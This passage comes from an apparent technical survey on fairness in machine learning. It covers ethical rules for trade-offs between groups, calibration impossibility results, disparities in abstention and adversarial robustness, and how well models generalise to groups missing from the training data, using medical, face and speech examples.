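The no-harm rule protects the majority's 4% error even if the current model reached it through training that neglected the minority. It therefore forbids the trade, however much the minority would gain. The rule is also easier to satisfy when the current model is less accurate. If the current errors were 10% and 30%, the trade would easily satisfy it.

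A minimum standard does not depend on the current model, but someone has to choose the level. If it were set at 10%, none of the four models would qualify. The developer would then have to find better data, ask for a lower standard or not deploy the model.

Both rules must be checked on held-out data and are hard to verify for small groups, such as the young men, who account for only eight cancers in the skin images.

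### Equality, priority and enough

The rules correspond roughly to positions in moral philosophy. Strict egalitarians hold that equality is good in itself, so they consider levelling down an improvement in at least one respect even if nobody benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate a standard objection with an example from Christiano and Braynen, in which a lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard. If equality were all that mattered, it would be better for all three to drown than for two to survive.

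Few egalitarians accept that conclusion. Pluralists value equality alongside people's welfare, so they can prefer a model that makes fewer errors for everyone. Equality may also have benefits, such as reducing stigma or resentment. Mittelstadt and colleagues say these benefits could in principle justify levelling down, but argue that fairness researchers rarely measure them.

Prioritarians care about how well off people are, not about the gap between them, and give extra weight to benefits for those who are worse off. In the first table, they would prefer the trade to the gain for both only if they counted minority errors more than 7.2 times as heavily as majority errors. The maximin rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, is the ethical counterpart of group DRO. It ranks options only by how the worst-off group fares, so the trade is better under it however much the majority loses.

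Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, so they would set a minimum standard and tolerate inequality above it. The main ethical decision is then which standard to set. A standard for overall error may be the wrong one, because sufficientarians are concerned with people's welfare, and two models with the same error rate can affect it very differently. In cancer screening, a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary scan, while a missed case can deprive a patient of the chance of early treatment.

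## Effects on calibration, abstention and resistance to manipulated inputs

An error rate measures how often a model is wrong about a group, but a doctor treating one patient needs a calibrated risk estimate. Among patients the model puts at 70% risk, about 70% should turn out to be ill. Training that evens out error rates across groups can make these estimates less calibrated. It can also change which cases the model is unsure about and how easily someone could fool it with manipulated inputs.

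### Calibration within groups

A model is calibrated within groups if its scores match the observed frequencies in each group separately. With S for the score, G for the group and Y = 1 for illness, the condition is

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,\ G=g)=s\quad\text{for every score } s \text{ and group } g.$$

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) focuses on whether people with the same score face the same true risk regardless of group, but adds that the right measure depends on the clinical use. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that when these risks differ, decisions based on the score are less justified for one group than for the other.

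Calibration conflicts with equal error rates when an illness is more common in one group. Suppose it affects 20% of one group and 40% of another, and a model that answers only "positive" or "negative" detects 80% of ill people and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy people in both groups.

| Per 1,000 people | Ill | Ill, positive | Healthy, positive | Positives who are ill | Negatives who are ill |
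|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% | 5% |
| Second group | 400 | 320 | 60 | 84% | 13% |

Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of positive results that are correct. Here it is 67% in one group and 84% in the other, so no single estimate of the probability that a positive result is correct would be accurate for both groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. If a share p of a group is ill, the model correctly flags p(1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, all among the healthy share, 1 − p. The false positive rate is therefore

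$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If p differs between groups, a model with equal precision across groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates, unless it produces no false alarms, in which case the right-hand side is zero in every group. A model can have equal precision and equal detection rates, but *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that its false positive rates must then differ. In the example, lowering the second group's precision to 67% while still detecting 80% of its ill members would mean false alarms for 27% of its healthy members.

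Chouldechova's formula settled part of a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the tool rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Its developer replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. According to the formula, if precision and detection rates were equal across the two groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The tool also detected a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which raises the ratio further.

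### What the impossibility results rule out

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no answers. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for ill people, and equal average scores across groups for healthy people. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates (the same share of ill people) or prediction is perfect.

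A short calculation shows why. Let b be a group's base rate, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores of its ill and healthy members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to b, so b = b m₁ + (1 − b) m₀, and therefore

$$m_0=\frac{b}{1-b}\,(1-m_1).$$

If ill people have an average score of 0.7 in both groups, healthy people must average 0.075 where the base rate is 20% and 0.20 where it is 40%. When base rates differ, both averages can match across groups only if m₁, the average for ill people, is 1 and m₀, the average for healthy people, is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that nearly satisfying the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to any scoring method, including human judgement. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) shows that the conflict remains even if only a weighted sum of the error rates has to match.

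Despite the theorem, calibrated scores can still give equal error rates at one chosen threshold. In the example, a model could score the first group's members 0.67 or 0.05 and the second group's 0.84 or 0.13. These scores are calibrated within both groups, and a threshold of 0.5 gives both the same error rates. The healthy members' average scores still differ, at 0.11 and 0.20, as the theorem requires. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, derived the exact conditions under which such scores exist, and removed the differences in COMPAS's error rates while keeping it calibrated.

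This agreement depends on the threshold, and raising it to 0.75 would flag nobody in the first group. If error rates were equal at every threshold, the groups would have identical score distributions among the ill and among the healthy, which the theorem rules out for calibrated scores when base rates differ. Label-conditional removal aims for these identical distributions, so if it fully succeeded it would break calibration. The chest X-ray models with smaller fairness gaps had calibration errors that differed more between groups, which suggests that the conflict matters in practice even at a single threshold.

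A developer can also equalise error rates by making the scores less informative. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gradually degraded Black defendants' risk scores while holding the threshold at 25%. Their false positive rate matched white defendants' only when the scores' AUC had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. This levels down and adds a further injustice, because the Black defendants who would still have been detained were no longer the riskiest ones.

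Recalibrating each group separately corrects the risk scores but can raise or lower error rates. If a model gives some patients in one group a risk of 60% when their true risk is 40%, recalibration moves them below a 50% threshold, reducing false alarms but increasing missed cases. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit method for clinical risk models, therefore treats group-by-group recalibration as a remedy for calibration error, not for unequal error rates. Tan and colleagues also found, when they added patients from other hospitals, that recalibration did not reliably make up for badly chosen data.

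### Precision against detection

Lowering the decision threshold or giving ill patients more weight in training can help a model find more ill people, but it can also make each positive result less likely to be correct.

| | Detection | False alarm rate | Ill, flagged | Healthy, flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 5% | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| After | 90% | 20% | 90 | 180 | 33% |

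The change detects 30 more ill people but also produces 135 more false alarms. Precision falls because the false alarm rate quadruples while the detection rate rises by only half. If the false alarm rate had also risen by half, to 7.5%, precision would have stayed at 57%. Robust training can produce the same trade-off, which may help explain the negative link that *Change is Hard* reports between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision.

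Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what follows a positive result. Thirty diagnoses may justify 135 extra harmless follow-up scans, but probably not 135 extra operations.

### Several measures in intensive care

Al Noman and colleagues' recent study of intensive care deaths tests how far such measures disagree. Of the 4,400 patients in its test set, 494 died, so a rule that predicted survival for everyone would be 89% accurate and detect no deaths. A reweighted model could therefore look accurate while missing most of the deaths.

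They also divided the patients by ethnicity, gender and insurance at once to evaluate the model whose last layer they had replaced and trained on balanced groups. The table shows five of the 30 combinations, with precision calculated from the published rates.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Deaths detected | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, Medicare | 113 | 18 | 94% | 12% | 61% |
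| Black women, other insurance | 106 | 5 | 40% | 19% | 10% |
| Women of "Other" ethnicity, Medicare | 129 | 24 | 92% | 37% | 36% |
| White women, other insurance | 543 | 41 | 68% | 15% | 27% |
| White men, Medicare | 797 | 101 | 78% | 23% | 33% |

Women of "Other" ethnicity with Medicare had the highest false alarm rate in the table, more than twice that of white women with other insurance. But their alarms were more likely to be correct, because 19% of these women died, compared with 8% of the white women. A hospital would conclude that the model served them worse if it looked only at false alarms, but better if it looked at detection or precision.

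The model detected 81% of deaths among Black patients as a whole, but this overall rate obscures the contrast between the first two rows. That contrast is uncertain. The model detected two of five deaths among Black women with other insurance, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 77%. For Black women with Medicare, the interval runs from about 74% to 99%. Detection varied less across larger groups, ranging from 68% to 78% in the four biggest combinations among white patients.

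The results come from a single health system. Al Noman and colleagues decline to rank the methods overall, because that would require a clinically chosen threshold or an agreed weight for each kind of error. They also cite a 2026 study by Yoon and Kwak in which adjusting a model for race or for gender had side effects on the other.

Audits can misidentify the cause of a disparity as well as the worst-served group. In 48 *KAISEN* runs, both the model and noisy labels contributed to the disparity, but the diagnostic could report only one cause. It attributed the disparity to the model in 21 runs and to the labels in 27. A hospital that acted on such a result would address only one of the two causes.

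### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A model can also decline to answer when it is unsure and leave the case to a doctor. This is called abstention or selective classification, and the share of cases the model answers is its coverage. Abstention usually raises average accuracy on the cases the model answers, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that it can also widen accuracy gaps between groups.

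"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" tested abstention in networks trained to minimise average loss on five datasets with spurious correlations, including CelebA, Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Abstaining on the least confident cases raised average accuracy on all five. On MultiNLI, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more, because its confident answers about that group were wrong more often than its less confident ones. Results on the other three datasets were mixed. One of these was a version of CheXpert whose difficult cases include patients with fluid around the lungs but no chest tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

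The explanation lies in how confidence is distributed within each group. For a two-way choice, Jones and colleagues compute confidence from the probability p̂ that the network gives its own answer:

$$c=\tfrac12\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}.$$

It is zero at 50% and about 1.1 at 90%. The margin M is c when the answer is right and −c when it is wrong. A model that abstains below a confidence of τ keeps the two ends of the margin distribution, and its accuracy on the cases it answers is

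$$A(\tau)=\frac{P(M\ge\tau)}{P(M\ge\tau)+P(M\le-\tau)}.$$

Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model abstains below τ = 1.

| Group's average margin | Accuracy on all cases | Share answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 34% | 71% |
| −0.3 | 38% | 34% | 29% |

In a group with an average margin of 1.0, abstention removes the low-confidence answers, which include many of the errors, and leaves few confident errors. In a group centred below zero, most of the confident answers are wrong, so removing the low-confidence ones lowers accuracy. If 90% of people belong to the top row and 10% to the bottom row, overall accuracy still rises from 80% to 91%, which hides the decline in the smaller group.

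Jones and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for a family of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve. Accuracy rises with abstention if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below. Even when the worst group's accuracy rises, it usually rises less than it would if the same numbers of right and wrong answers were spread over the groups at random. To match that random baseline, a group with 24% errors would need a density of borderline cases at least six times that of a group with 4% errors.

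Group DRO, which needs group labels, removed most of the problem. It made both accuracy and margin distributions similar across groups. Abstention then helped the worst group on every dataset, though small shortfalls remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert.

More recent studies find the same problem. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), abstaining on uncertain cases improved income predictions from census data, but false negative rates differed by up to 40 percentage points between white men and Black women. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes such effects to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups.

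Abstention rates can be similar across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how students will answer questions. When the models abstained on 20% of cases overall, the rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender category. It rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones. Equal abstention rates are weaker evidence of reliability across groups than equal accuracy, since the bottom two rows of the table have the same coverage but very different results.

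The gap between groups also depends on what happens to the cases the model passes on. If a doctor handles them and is right 90% of the time in every group, the combined accuracy of model and doctor in the example is 93% for the top group and 69% for the bottom one. The gap shrinks from 46 points to 24, even though the gap in the model's own answers has grown, because the doctor sees more of the cases that the model handles badly. This benefit disappears if doctors also do worse with the bottom group, or if its members have to wait longer for a decision.

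*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a method that abstains only when there is enough evidence to reject both possible predictions for a subgroup. The method therefore doesn't withhold predictions from a subgroup just because it is small. However, small subgroups rarely have enough data to reject either prediction, so some of the predictions they receive may have little evidence behind them.

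### Deliberately altered inputs

The main defence against inputs that somebody has altered to fool a network is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered versions of its training examples. It minimises the loss after the worst change δ within a size limit ε:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;(x+\delta,y))\Big].$$

The adversarial training objective resembles that of group DRO, but its inner maximum is over changes to each input rather than mixtures of groups. It does not ensure that different people are equally protected.

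Inputs are easier to manipulate when they lie closer to the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) estimated this distance for networks that predict age from photographs of faces. In the UTKFace collection, images of Black people tended to be less robust than others, and images of Asian people more robust, in every network compared. The result applies to networks with ordinary training, which had no defence against manipulated inputs. The robustness measure also counts only correct predictions but divides by the size of the whole group, so lower accuracy can look like lower robustness.

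The best-known evidence that adversarial training protects unequally comes from object recognition. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a balanced set of small images. Under attack, it recognised 67% of automobiles and 17% of cats. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) describes several later methods that try to raise the worst class's accuracy, for example by penalising variation between classes or choosing training settings for each class. These classes are the labels the network predicts, whereas people in a demographic group, such as women or older patients, can receive any label. Success with object classes therefore doesn't show that a method protects demographic groups equally.

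There is less direct evidence about people, and it is less consistent. *Measuring Equality in Machine Learning Security Defenses* (2023) tested defences for speech recognition. On AudioMNIST, a small dataset with balanced contributions from its speakers, adversarial training was associated with more equal protection across accents and ages. On a second dataset, it was associated with less equal protection across all the groups, especially by age.

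Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, studied whether attacks widen the gap between men and women in a model's decisions. They trained models to predict whether people in the Adult census data earn more than $50,000, without using sex as an input. Their attacks altered numerical entries such as age and working hours. They also trained a version that limits the squared difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities to 0.015, which allows a difference of about 12 percentage points. The table gives results for a small neural network. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of high and low earners classified correctly. Both gaps are men's rate minus women's, in percentage points.

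| Training | Balanced accuracy: original | Balanced accuracy: altered | Gap in positive predictions: original | Gap in positive predictions: altered | Gap in detection: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 | 24.2 | 6.4 |
| Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 | 18.9 | 9.9 |
| Adversarial, with limit | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 | 9.6 | −9.8 |

Adversarial training prevented about 90% of the gap's widening under attack but barely changed the original gap. This agrees with *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023), which argues mathematically that training against attacks on accuracy also makes measures of fairness more stable. In an earlier experiment on the same census data, which Rivas and Frank cite, adversarial training increased another measure of unfairness, based on unequal error rates.

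The limit roughly halved the gap in positive predictions but lowered balanced accuracy by 3 points. It also reversed the gap in detection, so the model found a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. On unaltered data, detection fell by 11 points for men and rose by 6 for women, so part of the apparent gain came from worse detection for men. The tightest limit cut the gap in positive predictions to 2.9 points under attack, but women's detection rate was 22.5 points above men's. With only three repetitions, the size of these reversals is uncertain. Rivas and Frank did not apply the same limit to ordinary training, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial training improves or worsens the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

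Fairness training can also make a network easier to fool. In *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) explain this with two equally large groups whose measurements follow bell curves, one narrow and one wide. The model has to predict which group each measurement comes from. Suppose the narrow group has an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the wide group has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The most accurate boundary, at 0.24, gives error rates of 11% in the narrow group and 35% in the wide one. Moving the boundary to −0.33 makes both error rates 25%, but puts it where the narrow group's members are densely packed. If an attacker can shift every measurement by 0.3, the average error rate rises by about 6 points with the first boundary and 8 with the second. The second boundary's error rates also become unequal again, at 36%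 in the narrow group and 30% in the wide one.

Tran and colleagues found the same tendency in image networks, where a penalty on unequal losses reduced the average distance to the decision boundary. In these experiments too, the groups were the categories the network had to predict, such as ethnicity or age band in UTKFace, so the results don't establish that the effect occurs when a network makes a diagnosis across demographic groups. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) adds that giving an under-represented group more influence in training can make that group more vulnerable to attack.

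Tran and colleagues propose capping the loss on each example as a partial remedy. Under the usual loss, a few badly misclassified people can move the decision boundary much closer to other people. The cap gives these cases no more weight than any other clear mistake, and with it the fair networks made fewer errors under attack. It also limits the weight of mislabelled examples, along with that of correctly labelled patients whom the network badly misclassifies, which is a drawback.

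## Groups absent from the training data

Most of the methods described so far need training examples from every group they are meant to protect. But a hospital or phone company will eventually serve people from a group with no examples in the training data. Training a model to perform better on the worst-served group may help these people too, depending on how they differ from the people in the data.

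### Unlabelled, rare and absent

Suppose a clinic trains a network on 10,000 skin images and worries about patients with very dark skin.

| Situation | Training data | What training can do |
|---|---|---|
| Present but unlabelled | 1,000 images of dark skin, no record of skin tone | The images affect the loss, and clustering or CVaR training may find them |
| Present but very rare | 10 images, with skin tone recorded | Each image can have a large weight, but ten images show few of the ways a disease can look |
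| Absent | None | Nothing directly; the network has to rely on what it learned from other people |

When a group is absent from the training data, reweighting has no examples to give extra weight to, and group DRO has none from which to compute the group's average loss. This case is known as attribute generalisation in the four-shift taxonomy.

### From the worst seen group to a new one

There is an argument that training for the worst seen group protects new groups as well. Because it limits the risk of every mixture of the seen groups, it also protects a new group that is such a mixture. The argument has three premises:

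1. The new group is a mixture of groups in the training data.
2. The data within each of those groups stay the same.
3. Low error in training predicts low error in use.

The first premise holds for a new town whose patients come from two known groups in unfamiliar proportions. It fails for people with very dark skin if everyone in the training data has light skin, because no mixture of light-skinned patients produces their images. The second fails if, for example, a known group starts using different cameras. The third is doubtful for small groups even when nothing else changes. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* proves a bound on worst-group risk with a term proportional to √(ln G / n), where G is the number of groups and n is the size of the smallest. With four groups, the square root is about 0.03 when the smallest group has 1,387 examples and 0.16 when it has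 56.

If the new group is only approximately a mixture, a weaker guarantee remains. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Write P for the distribution of cases in the new group and Q for a mixture of the seen groups, where a case z is an input with its correct label. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of cases. The difference in risk is then

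$$R_P-R_Q=\sum_z \ell(z)\,\big(P(z)-Q(z)\big)\ \le\sum_{z:\,P(z)>Q(z)}\big(P(z)-Q(z)\big)=\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The inequality holds because the loss is at most 1 where P is larger, and dropping the cases where Q is larger only removes terms that are negative or zero. The mixture's risk cannot exceed that of the worst seen group, so choosing the nearest mixture gives

$$R_{\text{new}}(\theta)\ \le\ \max_g R_g(\theta)+\min_q \mathrm{TV}\Big(P_{\text{new}},\ \sum_g q_gP_g\Big).$$

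Suppose the worst seen group has an error of 10%. If 95% of the new group's cases follow some mixture of the seen groups and the other 5% are unfamiliar, the distance is at most 0.05 and the new group's error is at most 15%.

The bound is useless if the new group is easy to recognise. Suppose a program flags 98% of the new group's images and only 2% of each seen group's. It then flags 2% of any mixture of the seen groups, so the distance between the new group and any such mixture is at least 0.96. The limit on the new group's error becomes 10% + 96% = 106%, which rules nothing out. Groups will often be this easy to recognise in images, since networks can recognise race even from X-rays.

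When the bound is useless, the network may still work, but any guarantee has to come from further assumptions about the network or the people. One option is to measure the distance between representations instead of images, because the final layer uses only the representations. This distance can be much smaller, which is a theoretical reason to remove group information, but measuring it requires data from the new group.

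Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, control how fast the guarantee weakens with distance. They combine the predictions of eight fixed language models and look for the combination with the smallest κ for which

$$R(q)\le\tau+\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{for every mix of labels } q,$$

where q_ref is the original mix of labels and τ is an acceptable risk there. With τ = 0.2 and κ = 0.5, a mix at a distance of 0.4 has a risk of at most 0.4. On CivilComments, the set of online comments, worst-group accuracy was 59.7%, compared with 57.7% for a DRO method and 56.8% for minimising average loss. However, the guarantee covers only changes in how common each label is. It assumes that comments with a given label stay the same, so it does not extend to a new kind of comment.

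### The 2023 benchmark

*Change is Hard* is the broadest comparison of robust methods that includes unseen attributes. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models to test 20 algorithms on 12 datasets: six of images, two of general text, three of chest X-rays and one of clinical notes. The algorithms included average-loss training, group DRO, CVaR training, training twice, several kinds of reweighting, last-layer retraining and methods that align representations. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then repeated the best one with three random seeds.

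In one experiment, researchers separated the network's representation from its classifier, the final layer, and trained each part either in the ordinary way or with balanced data. They averaged the results over datasets with the same main shift. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, relative to average-loss training.

| Main shift | Balanced training of the representation | Balanced training of the classifier |
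|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the classifier helped a great deal when the main problem was a spurious correlation or a rare label, but not when the attributes were new. Yang and colleagues conclude that ordinary features are good enough for only some shifts, contrary to the broader claims for last-layer retraining.

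Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds and from 41.7% to 75.8% on CheXpert, but gains were small and inconsistent on the three datasets with unseen attributes.

| Worst-group accuracy | ImageNetBG | NICO++ | Living17 | Average of all 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 76.8% | 35.0% | 27.7% | 59.9% |
| Group DRO | 76.4% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 64.5% |
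| Last-layer retraining | 74.4% | 38.0% | 26.3% | 66.2% |
| Classifier retrained with reweighting | 77.5% | 33.3% | 33.1% | 65.4% |

None of the alternatives that Yang and colleagues tabulate beat average-loss training on all three datasets. Some did better on one of them, so the average drop of 0.4 points includes some gains, such as 5.4 points on Living17 (last row).

This result may not apply directly to people, because the unseen attributes were mostly types of object and backgrounds. ImageNetBG changes the background behind an object, and Living17 tests whether a network can classify kinds of animal that were missing from its training data. An unfamiliar breed of dog may differ from familiar breeds more, or less, than an unfamiliar accent differs from familiar accents.

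The other reason is that no group labels were available for training or validation in the headline setting. Methods that need groups used class labels instead, so "group DRO" in the table minimised the loss of the worst class. On Living17 and ImageNetBG, reweighting produced exactly the same figures as average-loss training, probably because the classes were already equal in size. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether balancing known demographic groups helps an absent one. When group labels were available for training, methods designed to use them did much better overall.

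The lack of group labels did less harm when the researchers chose between versions of a model. On six datasets, they stopped training when accuracy on the worst class peaked, which requires no group labels. Worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point, compared with 15.0 points below when they stopped at the highest overall accuracy. These results qualify the earlier view that group labels are essential for validation, at least where groups and classes are closely linked.

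Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, and the relationship was nearly linear. Yang and colleagues found similar conflicts with other measures and advise against judging a model by worst-group accuracy alone.

More pretraining data helped consistently. Worst-group accuracy on images rose significantly when the researchers replaced ImageNet-1K, the usual pretraining dataset, with the larger ImageNet-21K, and rose again with the even larger SWAG. Pretraining on labelled images usually worked better than pretraining without labels. No network design was best in every case. Part of the benefit for unseen attributes may be that larger datasets already contain them, so an attribute missing from the final training data is not new to the network.

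### Leaving an ethnic group out of face recognition

Experiments that deliberately exclude a group from training give more direct evidence. In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) trained face recognition networks on a dataset with about 7,000 people in each of four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They trained one network on all four groups and four others on only three groups each. They then tested how well each network could tell whether two photographs showed the same person, using 6,000 pairs per group, with both photographs in a pair from the same group.

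The network trained on all groups was 92.92% accurate on African pairs, while the one trained without African faces was 80.25% accurate, which raised the error rate from about 7% to 20%. Random guessing would be 50% accurate, so the second network still transferred much of what it had learned from other faces.

Making a group rarer does much less damage than removing it. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) reports an experiment that removed half the people in one group from a training set of 28,000. The effect depended on how strongly the remaining faces resembled their group, as scored by an ethnicity classifier.

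| African people kept in training | Accuracy on African faces |
|---|---|
| All | 93.38% |
| Half, chosen at random | 91.92% |
| The half with the highest scores | 92.78% |
| The half with the lowest scores | 89.95% |

Removing a random half of the group from the training data lowered performance by 1.5 points, compared with 12.7 points for removing the whole group in the other experiment. Keeping only the people with the lowest scores lowered it by 3.4 points, although just as many people remained. A developer who counts people per group would miss this difference. The choice of people mattered less for Indian and Asian faces.

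Leaving a group out of the training data seems to harm face detection less than face recognition. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, labelled 16,256 images by perceived ethnicity and sex, then trained a face detector with one group left out at a time. For most groups, this had little effect. Removing Black faces increased the differences between groups the most, and the detector found these faces less often even when they were included. One person supplied all the labels, so some may reflect that person's errors.

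### Unseen skin tones

Early tests on skin images gave mixed results. *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022) reports on networks trained only on the two lightest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. For neutrophilic dermatoses, a family of inflammatory conditions, accuracy was 31.1% on types III and IV and 24.3% on the darkest types, V and VI. For psoriasis, it was 49.5% on types III and IV and 75.3% on the darkest. Accuracy therefore did not consistently fall as skin type moved further from the training group. *CIRCLe* (2022) trained on two skin types and tested on the other four. Penalising representations that change with skin colour gave higher accuracy than the baselines on every held-out skin type.

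*HypCBC* (2026) reports a more recent test of group DRO and its main alternatives. It divides the 16,577 images of Fitzpatrick17k into three groups by skin tone, trains on two and tests on the third. The task is to sort skin conditions into three classes. Every method uses features from the same pretrained network, DINOv2. One method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), is designed to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every training group.

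| AUC on the held-out skin types | I–II | III–IV | V–VI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 0.799 | 0.829 | 0.792 | 0.807 |
| Group DRO | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| IRM | 0.766 | 0.802 | 0.788 | 0.785 |
| Label-conditional adversarial removal | 0.797 | 0.824 | 0.800 | 0.807 |
| Hyperbolic features | 0.819 | 0.843 | 0.836 | 0.833 |
| *HypCBC* | 0.823 | 0.863 | 0.843 | 0.843 |

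Group DRO, which focuses training on the worse-performing of the two skin tones in the training data, did not help on the third, unseen skin tone. It performed slightly worse than average-loss training on the darkest skin, although the difference was about as large as the variation between runs. Removing information about skin tone made almost no difference on average.

The methods that did help used no skin-tone labels. They place features in a hyperbolic space, where room grows quickly with distance from the centre, which suits categories that branch like a tree. *HypCBC* adds a second classifier that can use only two numbers per image and penalises disagreement between the two classifiers, which discourages the main one from relying on fine detail. The gain disappeared when the second classifier could use 128 numbers, so it appears to depend on the narrow bottleneck.

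About 22% of the labels in Fitzpatrick17k are wrong, which adds uncertainty to all these figures. DINOv2 had also learned from a vast range of photographs, probably including people of every skin tone, so the held-out group was likely absent only from the medical training. Because no network in the table was trained on all three groups, the results don't show how much leaving a group out lowers performance.

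People from a group absent from the training data often differ from those in it in their diseases as well as their skin tone. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of these two differences. They froze several pretrained networks and trained a simple classifier on their features. They measured the effect of skin tone using 656 images with similar diagnoses across three skin-tone groups, and the effect of disease using 6,517 images dominated by conditions other than cancer, such as eczema and infections.

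A network trained to recognise skin cancers had a balanced accuracy of 0.62 on familiar conditions and 0.21 on unfamiliar ones, where guessing among the seven categories would give 0.14. The gap between skin tones was 0.10 to 0.18, depending on the network. The cancer network did worst on the lightest skin, while DINOv3, a general-purpose network, did worst on the darkest.

The effect of disease looks much larger than that of skin tone, but the evidence about skin tone is weak. Each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images. If three groups of 65 images each had a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone would produce an average gap of nearly 10 points between the highest and lowest measured accuracies. The simple classifier was also trained on all the skin tones, so this did not test its performance on a group wholly absent from the training data.

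A further analysis by Kunwor and colleagues supports the finding about disease. They checked how often an image's ten nearest neighbours in the network's features had the same condition. For the cancer network, the share was 42 points above chance on familiar conditions and 6 points above chance on unfamiliar ones. Its features barely distinguished the new diseases, so a new final layer could not have helped much. For DermLIP, a network pretrained on a wide range of skin conditions, the share was 23 points above chance. With ten labelled examples per category, a classifier using DermLIP's features reached a balanced accuracy of 0.41, compared with 0.19 for one using the cancer network's features. A clinic that expects new kinds of patients may therefore gain more from a broadly trained network and a few local labels than from a specialised network.

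### Unseen accents

Speech recognition has the most detailed results because researchers can test many unseen accents at once. In *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) pretrained networks on 960 hours of English audiobooks, then trained them on 100 hours of speech in five accents. They tested the networks on those five accents and nine others that were not in the 100 hours. The table gives word error rates for their largest ordinary network and for their own method.

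| Speakers | Ordinary network | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five seen accents | 6.9% | 5.5% |
| Canada, the worst seen accent | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| Average of nine unseen accents | 17.3% | 12.5% |
| Wales | 10.4% | 6.3% |
| New Zealand | 10.8% | 7.7% |
| India | 18.5% | 16.8% |
| Hong Kong | 19.8% | 12.2% |
| Singapore | 24.2% | 17.9% |

The ordinary network had a higher error rate on each of the nine unseen accents than on Canada's, which had the highest rate of the seen accents at 9.4%. Singapore's rate was 2.6 times Canada's. Among the unseen accents, error rates were lowest for those closest to the accents in the training data, such as Welsh.

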